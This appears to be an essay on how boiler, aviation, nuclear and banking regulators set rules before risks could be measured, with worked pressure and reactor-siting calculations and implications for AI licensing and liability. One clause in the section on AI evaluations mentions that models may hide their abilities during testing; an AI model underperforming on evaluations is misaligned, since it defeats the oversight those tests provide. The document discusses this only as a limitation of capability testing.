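# How nuclear, aviation, boiler and bank regulators worked before risk could be measured, and what that offers AI licensing and liability

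## Regulating a risk that cannot yet be measured

Governments have repeatedly licensed dangerous technologies before anyone could say how likely a disaster was. Civilian nuclear power is a well-documented case. In 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated reactors, issued *Reactor Site Criteria* (Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, Part 100), a rule on where companies could build them. Its opening section states that "insufficient experience has been accumulated" to write detailed standards that would relate numerically all the factors that affect whether a site is acceptable.

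The Commission was licensing power reactors anyway. It called Part 100 an interim guide, let applicants argue for factors it had left out, and expected better evidence to come from the plants it had already licensed. It also expected reactors to have an "extremely low probability" of accidents that release large amounts of radioactive material, but gave no figure. For novel designs it wanted the protection, whether distance from towns or engineered safeguards, to reflect "the lack of certainty that only experience can provide". The Commission could require more protection where it knew less, even without knowing the odds of an accident. Part 100 in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) refers instead to "a substantial base of knowledge".

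Legislators who want to license artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or to make developers pay for the harm those systems cause, are trying to regulate a risk that cannot yet be measured. Boiler inspectors, aircraft certifiers and bank examiners began in much the same position.

### Why rare disasters resist estimation

A risk estimate is a figure for how likely a given harm is and how large it would be. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, a history published by the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), lists the three questions behind such a figure, which John Garrick and Stanley Kaplan formulated in 1981: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? By the late 1940s reactor engineers believed they could give a fair rough answer to the third question, but they could not answer the second for another quarter of a century.

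In 1950 an Atomic Energy Commission safety committee, worried about the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington state, noted that proof of a one-in-a-million chance of disaster would settle its concerns (Wellock 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). In 1953 General Electric, which ran the reactors, proposed to treat a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions, estimate the chance of each one and combine the results. Eight months later, Bartel recounts, the company saw that this would not produce realistic figures. Its staff had difficulty imagining all the paths to failure, their failure records did not fit the statistical method, and the statisticians and engineers did not know each other's fields.

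Later attempts to quantify the risk produced conflicting numbers. WASH-740, a 1957 study by Brookhaven National Laboratory, estimated that a worst-case accident would cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. The AEC could estimate the likelihood only by polling experts, who suggested about one in a million per reactor per year, and the agency conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact value. When Brookhaven updated the study in the mid-1960s, one contractor used the thin operating record to conclude that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. A second estimate, based on judgment, failure data and system diagrams, ranged from 10⁻⁸ down to 10⁻¹⁶. The extremes differ by more than thirteen orders of magnitude. Wellock reports that the AEC's regulatory staff judged the estimates useless, and the agency did not publish the update.

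Waiting for data helps little because it takes a very long record to show that accidents are rare. Suppose accidents happen independently at a constant rate λ per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). The chance of seeing none in T reactor-years is e^(−λT), so a clean record of that length rules out a rate of λ or higher with confidence 1 − e^(−λT). The National Academies' *Science and Its Limits* gives the example of 1,500 reactor-years without a core melt, which justify only about 50 percent confidence that the true rate is no worse than 1 in 2,000. The formula gives 53 percent. Reaching 95 percent confidence takes about 3/λ reactor-years without an accident. That is 6,000 reactor-years for a rate of 1 in 2,000 and three million for one in a million, which would take a fleet of a thousand reactors three thousand years.

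Even that assumes the reactors stay the same, but by the mid-1960s power reactors were larger than those in the 1957 study and held more radioactive material, so experience with older plants applied only partly to new ones. A longer operating record also would not solve the problem General Electric met in 1953, because an accident path that nobody has thought of adds nothing to the calculated risk. In the late 1960s the same company put the odds of a reactor failing to shut down when it should below one in 400 trillion, while AEC staff thought one in a thousand reasonable for the failure of the shutdown system. The staff settled on informal goals of one in a million for major accidents overall and one in ten million for any single scenario, but as Wellock points out, nobody could verify that a plant met them.

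### Measuring an input instead

In 1915, the boiler code limited steam pressure without estimating the chance that a particular boiler would explode that year, which an inspector could not have known. The limit was based on the thickness of the boiler's plates, which the inspector could measure, and the tensile strength of the metal, which the steelmaker could test. It included a safety factor (the ratio of the load at which a part should fail to the load it may carry) to cover what nobody knew.

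Much confusion about regulating under uncertainty comes from treating these two kinds of measurement as one. A measurement-light rule is one that an official can apply without a risk estimate, but it may still require a lot of measuring. Part 100 required applicants to provide the containment building's leak rate and local weather data, which they used to calculate distances and radiation doses. A bank examiner needs to know a bank's equity. In each case, someone can check the quantity today on the object itself, and two competent people will get roughly the same answer.

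A rule that sets a quantity, such as a boiler's plate thickness or a bank's equity, cannot establish the link between that quantity and the harm. The link is physical for a boiler, because thicker plate of the same steel holds more pressure. It is looser for a bank, since equity absorbs losses but does not determine how large they will be. When the link is loose, the quantity is an easily measured proxy for the risk, and a firm can satisfy the rule while the danger grows. A rule that relies little on measuring risk therefore needs inputs that people can measure reliably, and some reason to think those inputs will keep tracking the harm.

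### Licensing and liability

A license is permission that someone must obtain before acting, and the agency that grants it can attach conditions or revoke it. Liability is a duty to pay after harm occurs. Licensing and liability require risk estimates at different points.

A licensing agency needs a risk estimate if the law requires it to license only activities below a stated level of risk, or to weigh expected harm against benefits case by case. It does not need one to check a weld or a banker's record of honesty. Whoever wrote the requirement for such a check had to judge that it was worth making, but they did so once for a whole class of cases and could revise that judgment after an accident.

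Liability only partly avoids the problem, even though a court sees the harm after the fact. In a negligence case the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this test as a formula: a defendant who omits a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. For a rare disaster, P is the number that cannot yet be measured. Under strict liability, a defendant pays for harm it caused whether or not it was careless, so the court does not need to estimate P. The company still does, to decide how much to spend on precautions, and so does the insurer, to set a premium.

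Congress faced this problem in 1957 while preparing the Price-Anderson Act, which combined private insurance for reactor operators with a government indemnity. It passed the act even though WASH-740, the report its atomic energy committee had requested for this purpose, gave a figure for the loss (L) but no solid one for its probability (P). In a review of 43 works, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) found that scholars now treat nuclear liability law as a possible precedent for catastrophic harm from AI. Nuclear liability law usually channels liability to the operator, limits the amount, and includes compulsory insurance or government indemnity.

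### Four regimes and their dates

All four regimes used rules of this kind for years. The dates below are for the United States, except where international rules determined the timing.

| Regime | Founding rule | Main devices | When quantified risk entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers | American Society of Mechanical Engineers' boiler code, 1914 edition | Safety factors, material tests, inspection | The code requires no accident probability for an ordinary boiler |
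| Civil aviation | Air Commerce Act, 1926 | Aircraft certification, fail-safe design, testing, service experience | Numerical limit on catastrophic system failures by 1988; international safety-management guidance from 2006 |
| Nuclear reactors | Atomic Energy Act, 1954; site criteria, 1962 | Distance, worst-case accidents, defense in depth, compulsory insurance | First full study 1975; NRC policy endorsing the method 1995; guide to its use in decisions 1998 |
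| Banks | National Currency Act, 1863 | Charters, examination, minimum capital | Banks' own models for market risk, 1996 |

The dates in the last column depend partly on what one chooses to count. The 1975 entry is the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), the first full probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which combines component failure rates along every identified path to an accident. Bartel dates the NRC's policy statement endorsing PRA to 1995. For aviation, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) places the turn to probabilistic methods between the late 1990s and the 2010s. Yet *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a 1988 Federal Aviation Administration document that already limits failures preventing safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. The dates are compatible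 because the 1988 limit applies to aircraft systems, while the later change concerned how whole organizations manage hazards.

AI raises the question again because many proposed and enacted rules rely on evaluations, which test what a system can do or tends to do, as evidence of its danger. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and then requires the provider to evaluate the model and reduce any risks found. Anyone with the training records can count the operations, but researchers dispute how reliable the evaluations are. Koessler and colleagues consider direct estimates of AI risk highly unreliable and capability tests much less uncertain, so they advise companies to act mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards. Touzet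 and colleagues answer that a capability score is only one input to a risk calculation. It leaves out who would misuse the system and against what target, and it may be less informative if models hide their abilities during testing.

### How mature industries mix fixed rules with probabilities

Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five use fixed requirements alongside probabilistic assessment. In a fixed, or "deterministic", analysis, engineers take a short list of severe events, assume pessimistic conditions and check whether the system would withstand each event, so the result is pass or fail. In a probabilistic analysis, they list as many accident sequences as they can find, thousands of them for a reactor, and use their most realistic data to estimate risks such as the yearly chance of core damage.

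Regulators differ in how much they rely on calculated probabilities. An airliner must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens. Banks rely more on probabilities. They calculate figures such as value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should not exceed on, say, 95 days in 100. Supervisors add stress tests with fixed scenarios because value-at-risk doesn't show how large the losses could be on the other five days. The US Navy's SUBSAFE program, which certifies that submarine hulls will stay watertight, is stricter than either. Its certifiers accept only evidence that someone can verify by observation, measurement or test, and they exclude probabilistic risk assessments because nobody can verify them. Engineers reserve probabilities for new hazards that have no track record, such as fires in lithium-ion batteries.

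SUBSAFE fits poorly with the view that fixed rules are only a stopgap until risk can be measured. But the survey describes industries decades after their founding, and all five sectors now combine fixed rules with probabilistic methods. It is therefore weak evidence of how fixed rules perform alone, as Part 100's had to in 1962, when there were no probabilistic methods to supplement them.

The early fixed rules also relied on rough estimates of probability, made by judgment and never written down as numbers. Bartel explains that reactor designers had to decide which accidents were "credible", and that they counted a loss of outside electrical power but left out a meteor strike. Touzet and colleagues argue that some AI harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that regulators should demand fixed guarantees against them. But passing design tests shows only that a reactor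 can survive the accidents its designers listed, so such rules cannot guarantee safety against others. Touzet and colleagues also doubt that anyone could yet draw up a complete and stable list for AI.

Regulators that have numbers for risk still rely on judgment to decide how to use them. Özcan found in *Establishing AI risk thresholds* that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk in nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, but the levels vary widely. In a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues, the acceptable frequency of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in a hundred billion per year, depending on the industry and country. Koessler and colleagues conclude that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from one another. US nuclear regulators use their numerical safety goals mainly to decide whether a new general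 requirement is worth imposing on plants. The operator then has to meet the requirement, which an inspector can usually check.

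## Safety factors in the early boiler code

The first federal safety law in the United States covered steamboats, and its boiler inspections failed largely because Congress gave the inspectors nothing specific to check. In April 1838 the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. That July, in the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, Congress told district judges to appoint inspectors who had no stake in making engines or boilers. Every six months an inspector had to examine a steamboat's boilers and certify whether, in his opinion, they were "sound and fit for use". The act did not define soundness, and the boat's owner paid the inspector five dollars for each inspection.

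*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994), a draft economic history of explosions on the western rivers, describes many of these inspections as perfunctory or fraudulent. The fee was the inspector's only income, so a strict inspector could expect owners to look for a more lenient one. Even a conscientious inspector learned little about a boiler's strength by looking at it. The statute set no standard, so it was hard to show that a certificate was wrong until the boiler burst.

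Congress had also put pressure on steamboat owners through a liability rule. In a suit over a burst boiler, the explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, so the victim did not have to argue about which precautions the odds had justified. Few victims sued, which Langlois and colleagues attribute partly to attitudes at the time and partly to owners having too little money to be worth suing.

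### From opinions to numbers

In 1852 the U.S. Congress set a benchmark for boiler pressure, which inspectors had until then judged by opinion alone. A new high-pressure boiler 42 inches in diameter, made of good iron plate a quarter of an inch thick, could carry at most 110 pounds per square inch (psi). Inspectors rated every other high-pressure boiler by comparing its strength with that one. In a yearly hydrostatic test, they also filled each boiler with water and pumped it up to one and a half times its working pressure. They could still use their judgment, but the certificate had to state whether they had set the pressure by the rule and, if not, why.

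The act also required manufacturers to stamp each plate with their name and the quality of the iron. Inspectors could put one safety valve beyond the crew's reach, and nobody could work as an engineer on a passenger steamer without a license from the inspectors. The government took over paying the inspectors. Congress dropped the presumption of negligence at the owners' urging. Another act in 1871 put the inspectors under a central service.

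These laws did not cover boilers on land, where most of the growth was. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) counts about 100,000 American boilers in service by 1890. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* reports that a typical engine ran at 80 psi by then, up from 30 psi in 1850, and that more than 2,000 boilers exploded in the 1880s. In March 1905 a boiler explosion leveled a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. A five-person Board of Boiler Rules then drafted a short set of rules, including a limit of 25 psi for cast-iron systems, and the state legislature endorsed them.

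In 1911 ASME appointed a committee to write standard specifications. Some manufacturers opposed any limit on steam pressure, and one Philadelphia engineer accused the society of spreading propaganda for state control of boiler design. The first edition, dated 1914, came out in 1915 and ran to 114 small pages, by ASME's account. The society had no power to enforce it, so states adopted it by law. Massachusetts still works this way. *Duties of board of boiler rules* requires the state's board to write its own rules or adopt those of a recognized engineering organization.

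### The pressure formula

The rule at the center of a boiler code comes from simple mechanics. Imagine cutting a cylindrical shell in half lengthwise. For each inch of its length, steam at pressure P pushes the halves apart with a force of P × 2R, where R is the inside radius. Two walls of thickness t hold the halves together, so the metal carries a stress of P × R / t. The shell should burst when that stress reaches the strength of the metal, less whatever strength the seam has lost to rivet holes. Dividing the bursting pressure by a safety factor gives the pressure an inspector may allow:

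P = (TS × t × E) / (R × FS)

The Iowa Administrative Code, in *Maximum allowable working pressure for steel boilers* (2012), applies this formula to power boilers installed before July 1983 and defines its terms:

- P is the maximum allowable working pressure, in psi.
- TS is the tensile strength of the plate, the stress at which it breaks. An inspector who does not know it assumes 55,000 psi for steel at up to 650°F.
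- t is the smallest thickness of the plates in the weakest ring of the shell, in inches.
- E is the efficiency of the lengthwise joint, meaning its strength as a fraction of the strength of solid plate.
- R is the inside radius of that ring, in inches.
- FS is the factor of safety.

A boiler shell of 55,000 psi steel half an inch thick, with a joint efficiency of 0.85 and a radius of 30 inches, has a calculated bursting pressure of 55,000 × 0.5 × 0.85 / 30, or about 779 psi. The inspector allows about 156 psi with a safety factor of 5, about 195 psi with a factor of 4, and about 223 psi with a factor of 3.5.

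The 1852 benchmark also implied a safety factor. At 110 psi, a shell with a 21-inch radius and quarter-inch walls carries a stress of 9,240 psi. If the iron had matched Iowa's default strength of 55,000 psi, solid plate would have had a safety factor of almost 6. A seam with 60 percent of the plate's strength would have reduced that to about 3.6, and weaker iron would have reduced it further.

### A margin taken from practice

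The formula describes a boiler exactly as designed, but a working boiler soon differs. The steel may come from a poor batch, the riveting may be bad, rust thins the plate, and an impatient operator may run the boiler too hard. In the foreword to its 1943 rules, ASME promised "reasonably certain protection of life and property" and a margin for deterioration in service.

The effects of such defects multiply. Suppose the steel in the example is 10 percent weaker than specified, corrosion has removed a fifth of the plate's thickness, and the joint's true efficiency is 0.70. The shell now bursts at about 462 psi instead of 779. The last column shows the margin left if the operator still runs the boiler at the pressure originally allowed.

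| Safety factor | When the code used it | Pressure allowed in the example | Real margin after these defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Before the Second World War | 156 psi | 3.0 |
| 4 | From the war until the late 1990s | 195 psi | 2.4 |
| 3.5 | From 1998 | 223 psi | 2.1 |

Nobody calculated the safety factor of 5 by adding up such defects. The California Industrial Accident Commission's *Tentative Boiler Safety Orders* (1916), a draft that incorporated the ASME code, reprint the code committee's letter to ASME. The committee wrote that it had considered the interests of both users and manufacturers and had avoided "departing too widely from present practice". Its advisers, who came from boilermakers, railroads, boiler users and an insurer, approved the rules unanimously. The code mostly required everyone to do what competent firms were already doing. The committee also asked for a permanent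 successor that would meet at least every two years to revise the rules.

Engineers could use practice as a guide because boilers exploded so often. There were more than 2,000 explosions in a decade among at most about 100,000 boilers, so at least one boiler in 500 exploded each year. Ruling out a rate that high with 95 percent confidence takes 1,500 boiler-years without an explosion, and 100,000 boilers accumulate that many in less than a week. Engineers therefore knew roughly how often boilers exploded in general, though they could not give the odds for any one boiler. If a common design or working pressure was badly wrong, they would soon hear about it.

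### Why the factor fell

The later reductions in the safety factor had mixed motives. *ASME Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code Evaluation and Equivalence Study* (Oland, Lower and Rose, 2017), an Oak Ridge National Laboratory report, reprints a history of the factor by Martin Bernstein and Lloyd Yoder. The factor on tensile strength was 5 until the Second World War, when the code committees cut it to 4 to save steel. The cut raised the allowed pressure on a given shell by a quarter.

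The next cut came partly from foreign competition. Most other countries did not apply a factor of about 4 to tensile strength. Competitors could base their design limits on yield strength alone, the stress at which metal starts to deform permanently. This allowed higher stresses and put users of the ASME code at a disadvantage in world markets. In 1996 the committees asked the Pressure Vessel Research Council, a closely associated research group, whether they could safely reduce the factor. The council reviewed improvements in construction since the early 1940s and reported favorably. In mid-1998 ASME approved a factor of 3.5 for a limited group of materials through special rulings, which it could issue faster than a full revision. Some states were slow to accept the rulings.

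Bernstein and Yoder also give technical reasons for smaller margins in general: better stress analysis, better ways of finding flaws without cutting the metal, quality control systems that the code imposed in 1973, and long satisfactory experience. These reduced the uncertainty that the safety factor had covered. They do not cite a calculated frequency of explosions as a reason. New data also sometimes led the committees to tighten the rules by considerably lowering the allowed stress at high temperatures.

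Half a century of service at a factor of 4 was evidence that 5 had been more than modern boilers needed. It is weaker evidence about the boilers of 1914, because manufacturers had improved their methods over the same period. At a 2007 meeting, the Indiana Boiler and Pressure Vessel Rules Board revisited its concern that owners of older vessels would cite the reduction to 3.5 to justify higher pressures, or to keep using vessels whose walls had thinned. Iowa's rule for boilers installed before July 1983 keeps 4 as the lowest allowed factor.

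### The checks behind each term

An inspector could trust the formula only if someone had checked the numbers that went into it. For tensile strength, the 1852 act relied on stamped plates and set a penalty of up to two years in prison for counterfeiting a stamp. The 1914 code had full material specifications and required a grade called "firebox quality" for pressurized steel plate exposed to the fire. Thickness had to be measured again as the boiler aged. Under the Unified Facilities Criteria (*UFC 3-430-07*), which the US military uses for its buildings, inspectors compute the pressure from the thickness they measure and allow for twice the corrosion they expect before the next inspection.

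Joint efficiency is harder to check, especially in a weld, where a flaw can be invisible from outside. Iowa's rule addresses this with a pressure limit instead of a larger safety factor. The owner of an old boiler with welded seams may not run it above 15 psi unless the builder X-rayed the seams and heat-treated them to relieve stress.

Even a boiler with a safety factor of 5 needs a working safety valve to limit the pressure when the fire keeps burning and the steam has no other outlet. In 1852 Congress made it a crime to weigh down a safety valve, with a penalty of $200 and up to 18 months in prison. California's draft orders also prohibited this and required internal and external inspections every year, which certified inspectors from insurance companies could do.

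The hydrostatic test checks all the terms together, but it must not damage the boiler. *Construction and Design of Boilers*, a handbook of the period, says that metal strained past its elastic limit stays deformed, and that this limit may lie anywhere from about 40 percent of tensile strength to nearly all of it. With a factor of 5, a test at one and a half times working pressure loads the shell to 30 percent of its calculated strength. With a factor of 3.5, the same test loads it to 43 percent, which would permanently stretch metal at the low end of the handbook's range. Even testing a boiler safely therefore requires better knowledge of the steel when the factor is smaller, which is one reason a separate limit on yield strength is useful.

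Regulators raised the factor when they had less of this evidence. California's draft set a minimum of 5.5 for boilers of unknown age with overlapping seams, and 6 for newly installed boilers without the ASME stamp. The military criteria require at least 5 or 6 for second-hand boilers, depending on the type of riveted seam. The Atomic Energy Commission later treated novel reactors similarly.

### What the explosion counts can show

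The best-measured evidence comes from steamboats, decades before the ASME code, and concerns similar devices. Langlois and colleagues combined records of explosions with estimates of how far passengers and crews traveled on the western rivers between 1825 and 1860. They found that the vague act of 1838 had no statistically significant effect on the explosion rate after allowing for the trend over time, the age of the fleet and crowding on board. The average rate fell from 0.023 explosions per million person-miles in 1833–37 to 0.010 in 1839–43, but it had already halved between the late 1820s and the mid-1830s.

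The 1852 act passes the same test. The figures imply 69 explosions in the five years up to 1852 and 47 in the eight years after it, while traffic grew. The average explosion rate fell from 0.0082 to 0.0023 per million person-miles, and the death rate fell by about three-quarters. The regression estimates that explosions after 1852 were about 65 percent lower than they would otherwise have been, with the other influences held constant. The economists also projected the earlier trend forward. The actual rate was 77 percent below the projection in 1853 but only 42 percent below it by 1860, because the projected rate kept falling.

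Other causes may explain some of that gap. In the years just before 1852, steamboats widely adopted a pump that kept water flowing to the boilers while the boat was stopped, when most explosions happened. Glass water gauges and wrought-iron boiler ends spread at about the same time. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a report on the causes of explosions, while an earlier study by the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, had a separate printing of only 500. When the economists tested other starting dates, they found no significant shift in 1848 or 1850 and a weaker one in 1854 and 1856, which supports the law as a cause. They give particular credit to the hydrostatic test, but the same act introduced every provision, so annual totals can't be used to separate the test's effect from that of the pressure limit or the licensing of engineers.

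Even the death counts are uncertain. An encyclopedia entry, *Steamboat Act of 1852*, attributes more than 700 deaths to seven boiler explosions in the eight months before the act. Figures from Langlois and colleagues imply about 240 deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852.

For boilers on land, ASME's histories give counts from before the code but none from after it. ASME calls the later safety record "outstanding" without giving a figure. Later counts alone would not show the code's effect, because the number of boilers and their pressures were changing. Insurers were also inspecting boilers before the code existed. The New England Historical Society writes that the Hartford company's inspectors found thousands of cracks a year and ordered repairs. Steel was improving too, and boilermakers were moving away from the riveted seam that failed at Brockton. The code contributed to some of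 these changes by specifying materials and giving insurers' inspectors common limits to enforce, so its effect is hard to isolate even in principle. A fair test would compare explosions per boiler in states that adopted the code early and late. Without that comparison, the code's share of any improvement remains unknown, though there is good mechanical reason to think that lowering the stress on the same plate prevented some bursts.

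### Cracks, heat and other gaps

The Brockton boiler had lap joints, in which the edge of one plate overlaps the next and rivets hold them together. The overlap keeps the shell from being a true circle, so changes in pressure bend the metal beside the seam. A crack can start there and grow for years between the plates, where an inspector cannot see it. The New England Historical Society attributes the Brockton explosion to such a crack, which widened as the boiler heated and cooled.

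The formula has no term for cracks that grow with use. Joint efficiency accounts only for the metal lost to rivet holes when the boiler is built. A boiler with a factor of 5 will burst at its ordinary working pressure once cracking has destroyed 80 percent of the seam's strength. In a hydrostatic test at one and a half times working pressure, the seam fails only if it has already lost 70 percent of its strength, so a boiler that has lost 60 percent passes and goes back into service.

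Engineers had discussed the danger of lap-seam cracks before Brockton. *American Machinist* published an article on a boiler explosion in December 1897. Farm Collector, a magazine for owners of old machinery, later reprinted it for its warning about these cracks. Regulators first responded by requiring larger safety margins. Iowa's rule requires a safety factor of 8 for horizontal tubular boilers with continuous lap seams longer than 12 feet, and California's draft capped every lap-seam boiler at 165 psi. Lowering the stress may slow a crack's growth, but it does not help inspectors find the crack. A butt joint, in which the plates meet edge to edge under riveted straps, removes the overlap.

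Heat can also weaken the metal while the pressure stays normal. A steamboat's pumps stopped when the boat did, and the water could then fall low enough to expose metal to the fire. Between 1831 and 1836, a Franklin Institute team blew up test boilers in a quarry and showed that a boiler could explode without a sudden rise in pressure. An inspector who had correctly calculated the shell's strength when cool would have overestimated its strength when overheated. The 1852 act therefore required at least four inches of water above the flues, and soft alloy plugs that melted and let steam escape if the boiler overheated.

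A safety factor protects against strength being somewhat lower, or load somewhat higher, than the designer calculated. It gives little protection against weakening that continues until no strength is left, or against a cause of failure the designer left out of the calculation. It also requires a known strength, so anyone proposing a safety factor for AI would first have to find a counterpart to tensile strength.

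Engineers dealt with many of those causes one at a time, as they learned about them. *Equivalent Safety Evaluation of the 2021 Edition* (Lower, Oland and Rose, 2022) treats brittle fracture, the slow stretching of hot metal, fatigue from repeated loads and stress corrosion as separate ways a vessel can fail. By 2001 the code ran to more than 16,000 pages. Much of that covered new materials, welding and nuclear components, but some was added because no single margin on tensile strength could cover every way a vessel fails.

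## Reactor siting by distance and the worst credible accident

Engineers learned to build safer boilers partly from the ones that exploded, but they could not develop reactors that way. In 1947 the AEC created a Reactor Safeguard Committee to review the reactors its laboratories and contractors proposed. Its chairman, the physicist Edward Teller, later explained that "the trials had to be on paper because the actual errors could be catastrophic". Thomas Wellock quotes him in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Ensuring Safety in the First Temple of the Atom*, an article on the first civilian reactor, which North Carolina State College built on its campus.

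The committee told each designer to imagine the worst "plausible mishap" and show in a written report that the design would prevent it or limit the harm. It worried about runaway chain reactions, leaks in ordinary operation, and fires, earthquakes or sabotage that could release radioactive material. The college chose a type of reactor whose chain reaction weakens as the reactor heats up, which made a runaway much less likely. It surrounded the reactor with very dense concrete to discourage saboteurs.

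The worst accident that reviewers considered believable for a given reactor became known as the maximum credible accident. The designer, who knew the reactor best, had to imagine the possible accidents, but nobody had to calculate how likely the worst one was.

### The exclusion formula

The early government reactors had no containment buildings, so distance was the public's main protection. The committee assumed that half of a reactor's fission products, the radioactive fragments left when uranium atoms split, would escape in a cloud. It allowed for weather and evacuation time, and looked for the distance at which a person would receive 300 roentgens over the whole body. Mazuzan and Walker (1984), in *Controlling the Atom*, call this an extremely severe dose. By 1948 the committee had a rule of thumb:

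R = 0.01 × √P

R is the radius in miles of the area the operator must control, and P is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. A reactor producing 10 megawatts (10,000 kilowatts) of heat needed a radius of one mile. One producing 3,000 megawatts of heat, enough for about 1,000 megawatts of electricity, needed 0.01 × √3,000,000, or about 17 miles. That circle covers about 940 square miles. Since area grows with the square of the radius, the formula required about 200 acres per megawatt of heat.

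This circle was surrounded by a "hazard area", where people could live but the committee wanted no large towns or important industry. The committee set no formula for the area's outer limit, which depended on local weather, terrain, water and earthquakes. It considered the danger there tolerable partly because a major accident was improbable in a well-designed and carefully run reactor.

### Containment in place of distance

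Utilities wanted to build near the cities they served because long power lines were expensive. General Electric's engineers had already found an alternative to distance. At West Milton, New York, 25 to 30 miles from Albany, Schenectady and Troy, they enclosed a reactor for submarine research in a large steel shell. Argonne National Laboratory then put a gastight concrete building around a reactor near Chicago, and containment soon became standard for American power reactors.

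By 1956 the AEC was accepting containment as a substitute for distance. Commissioner Willard Libby told a senator that a reactor could be close to a densely populated area if no significant amount of radioactive material would escape its containment. The agency approved a reactor with double containment at Indian Point, 24 miles from New York City. But it had no rule for how much distance a containment building could replace, so reviewers decided case by case.

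In 1958 the staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and its advisory committee considered a small reactor at Elk River, Minnesota. The applicant calculated that after a complete core melt, a person who stayed at the site boundary for eight hours could receive 4,800 rem to the thyroid. (The rem is a unit of radiation dose that accounts for biological harm.) The staff and the committee agreed that this was too high to accept as a standard. They discussed design changes and research that might lower the figure, then recommended approval anyway, with conditions on the containment and the surrounding land. Discussing the case later, one committee member pointed out that the committee always assumed the maximum credible accident would happen and had never analyzed how likely it was.

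The AEC first tried to publish general distances in 1959. It proposed an exclusion radius of at least a quarter of a mile. Large reactors would need half to three-quarters of a mile and would also have to be 10 to 20 miles from large cities. Industry objected to the fixed figures and the vague wording. A manager at Commonwealth Edison, which was building the Dresden reactor in Illinois, asked whether Dresden counted as large, since it would look small beside a 500-megawatt plant. The AEC withdrew the proposal. It then turned down a site offered by Jamestown, New York, and the city complained that the requirements had changed since talks began. Congress's atomic energy committee pressed for written criteria.

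### The 1962 calculation

Mazuzan and Walker describe the regulators' dilemma. If regulators planned for the worst conceivable accident, only sites hundreds of miles from populated areas would probably pass, but if they assumed that enough safety equipment would work, they could accept any site. As a compromise, they planned for the single equipment failure or operating error that would cause the most hazardous release. In a water-cooled reactor, this was a complete break in a main coolant pipe, after which the water flashes to steam, the fuel melts and some fission products enter the containment building. The regulators assumed that the building itself would hold.

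Part 100 required applicants to calculate three distances from such an accident. The AEC's staff published a worked method separately, as Technical Information Document 14844. In it DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues (1962), in *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites*, take a pressurized-water reactor through these steps:

1. Assume that the core releases all of its noble gases (mainly xenon and krypton), 50 percent of its halogens (chiefly iodine) and 1 percent of its solids. Together these carry about 15 percent of the core's fission-product radioactivity.
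2. Assume that half of the released iodine sticks to surfaces inside the building and the other half stays airborne.
3. Let the building leak 0.1 percent of its airborne contents per day, at a constant rate.
4. Let the leaked material drift at one meter per second through stable air that disperses it slowly, and keep the wind pointed at the same spot throughout.
5. Find the distance at which a person would receive 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid in the first two hours, whichever distance is longer. This is the radius of the exclusion area, which the operator controls.
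6. Repeat the calculation for a person who stays while the entire cloud passes. This gives the outer edge of the low population zone, where there must be few enough residents to evacuate or otherwise protect.
7. Multiply that second radius by one and a third. The nearest town of more than about 25,000 people must be at least this far away.

Very little iodine gets out in the first two hours. The core holds about 25,100 curies (a unit of radioactivity) of iodine-131 for each megawatt of heat output. Half of it leaves the core and half of that stays airborne, so about 6,300 curies can leak. Two hours is one-twelfth of a day, and the fraction of the core's iodine-131 that escapes is

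0.5 × 0.5 × 0.001 × 1/12 ≈ 1/48,000

or about half a curie per megawatt. Over the whole accident the total is about 72 curies, one part in 350, because most of the iodine decays before it can leak.

The table compares the resulting distances, in miles, with those from the 1948 formula.

| Heat output | Exclusion radius, 1948 | Exclusion radius, 1962 | Low population zone, 1962 | Distance to a town, 1962 |
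|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 3.2 | 0.25 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 500 MW | 7.1 | 0.43 | 6.5 | 8.7 |
| 1,000 MW | 10.0 | 0.67 | 10.3 | 13.7 |
| 1,500 MW | 12.2 | 0.88 | 13.3 | 17.7 |

For a 1,000-megawatt reactor, the exclusion radius fell from ten miles to two-thirds of a mile, even though the whole-body dose used to set it had fallen to about a twelfth of its earlier value. Containment accounts for most of the change. Part 100 called for a "demonstrable" leak rate, which engineers could test on the finished building. They had no comparable test for how much material an accident would release from the core, a quantity DiNunno and colleagues describe as unpredictable.

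### Margins in the method

To cover such gaps, the staff made pessimistic assumptions and estimated how far some of them overstated the dose. A real leak would slow as steam condensed, so assuming a constant rate might make the dose 5 to 10 times too high. Shifts in the wind over several days could reduce the dose by a factor of 2 to 50. About three-quarters of the time, the weather would disperse the cloud 5 to 1,000 times better than the method assumed. DiNunno and colleagues admitted that the results were approximations, "sometimes relatively poor ones", but believed the errors made the distances too long.

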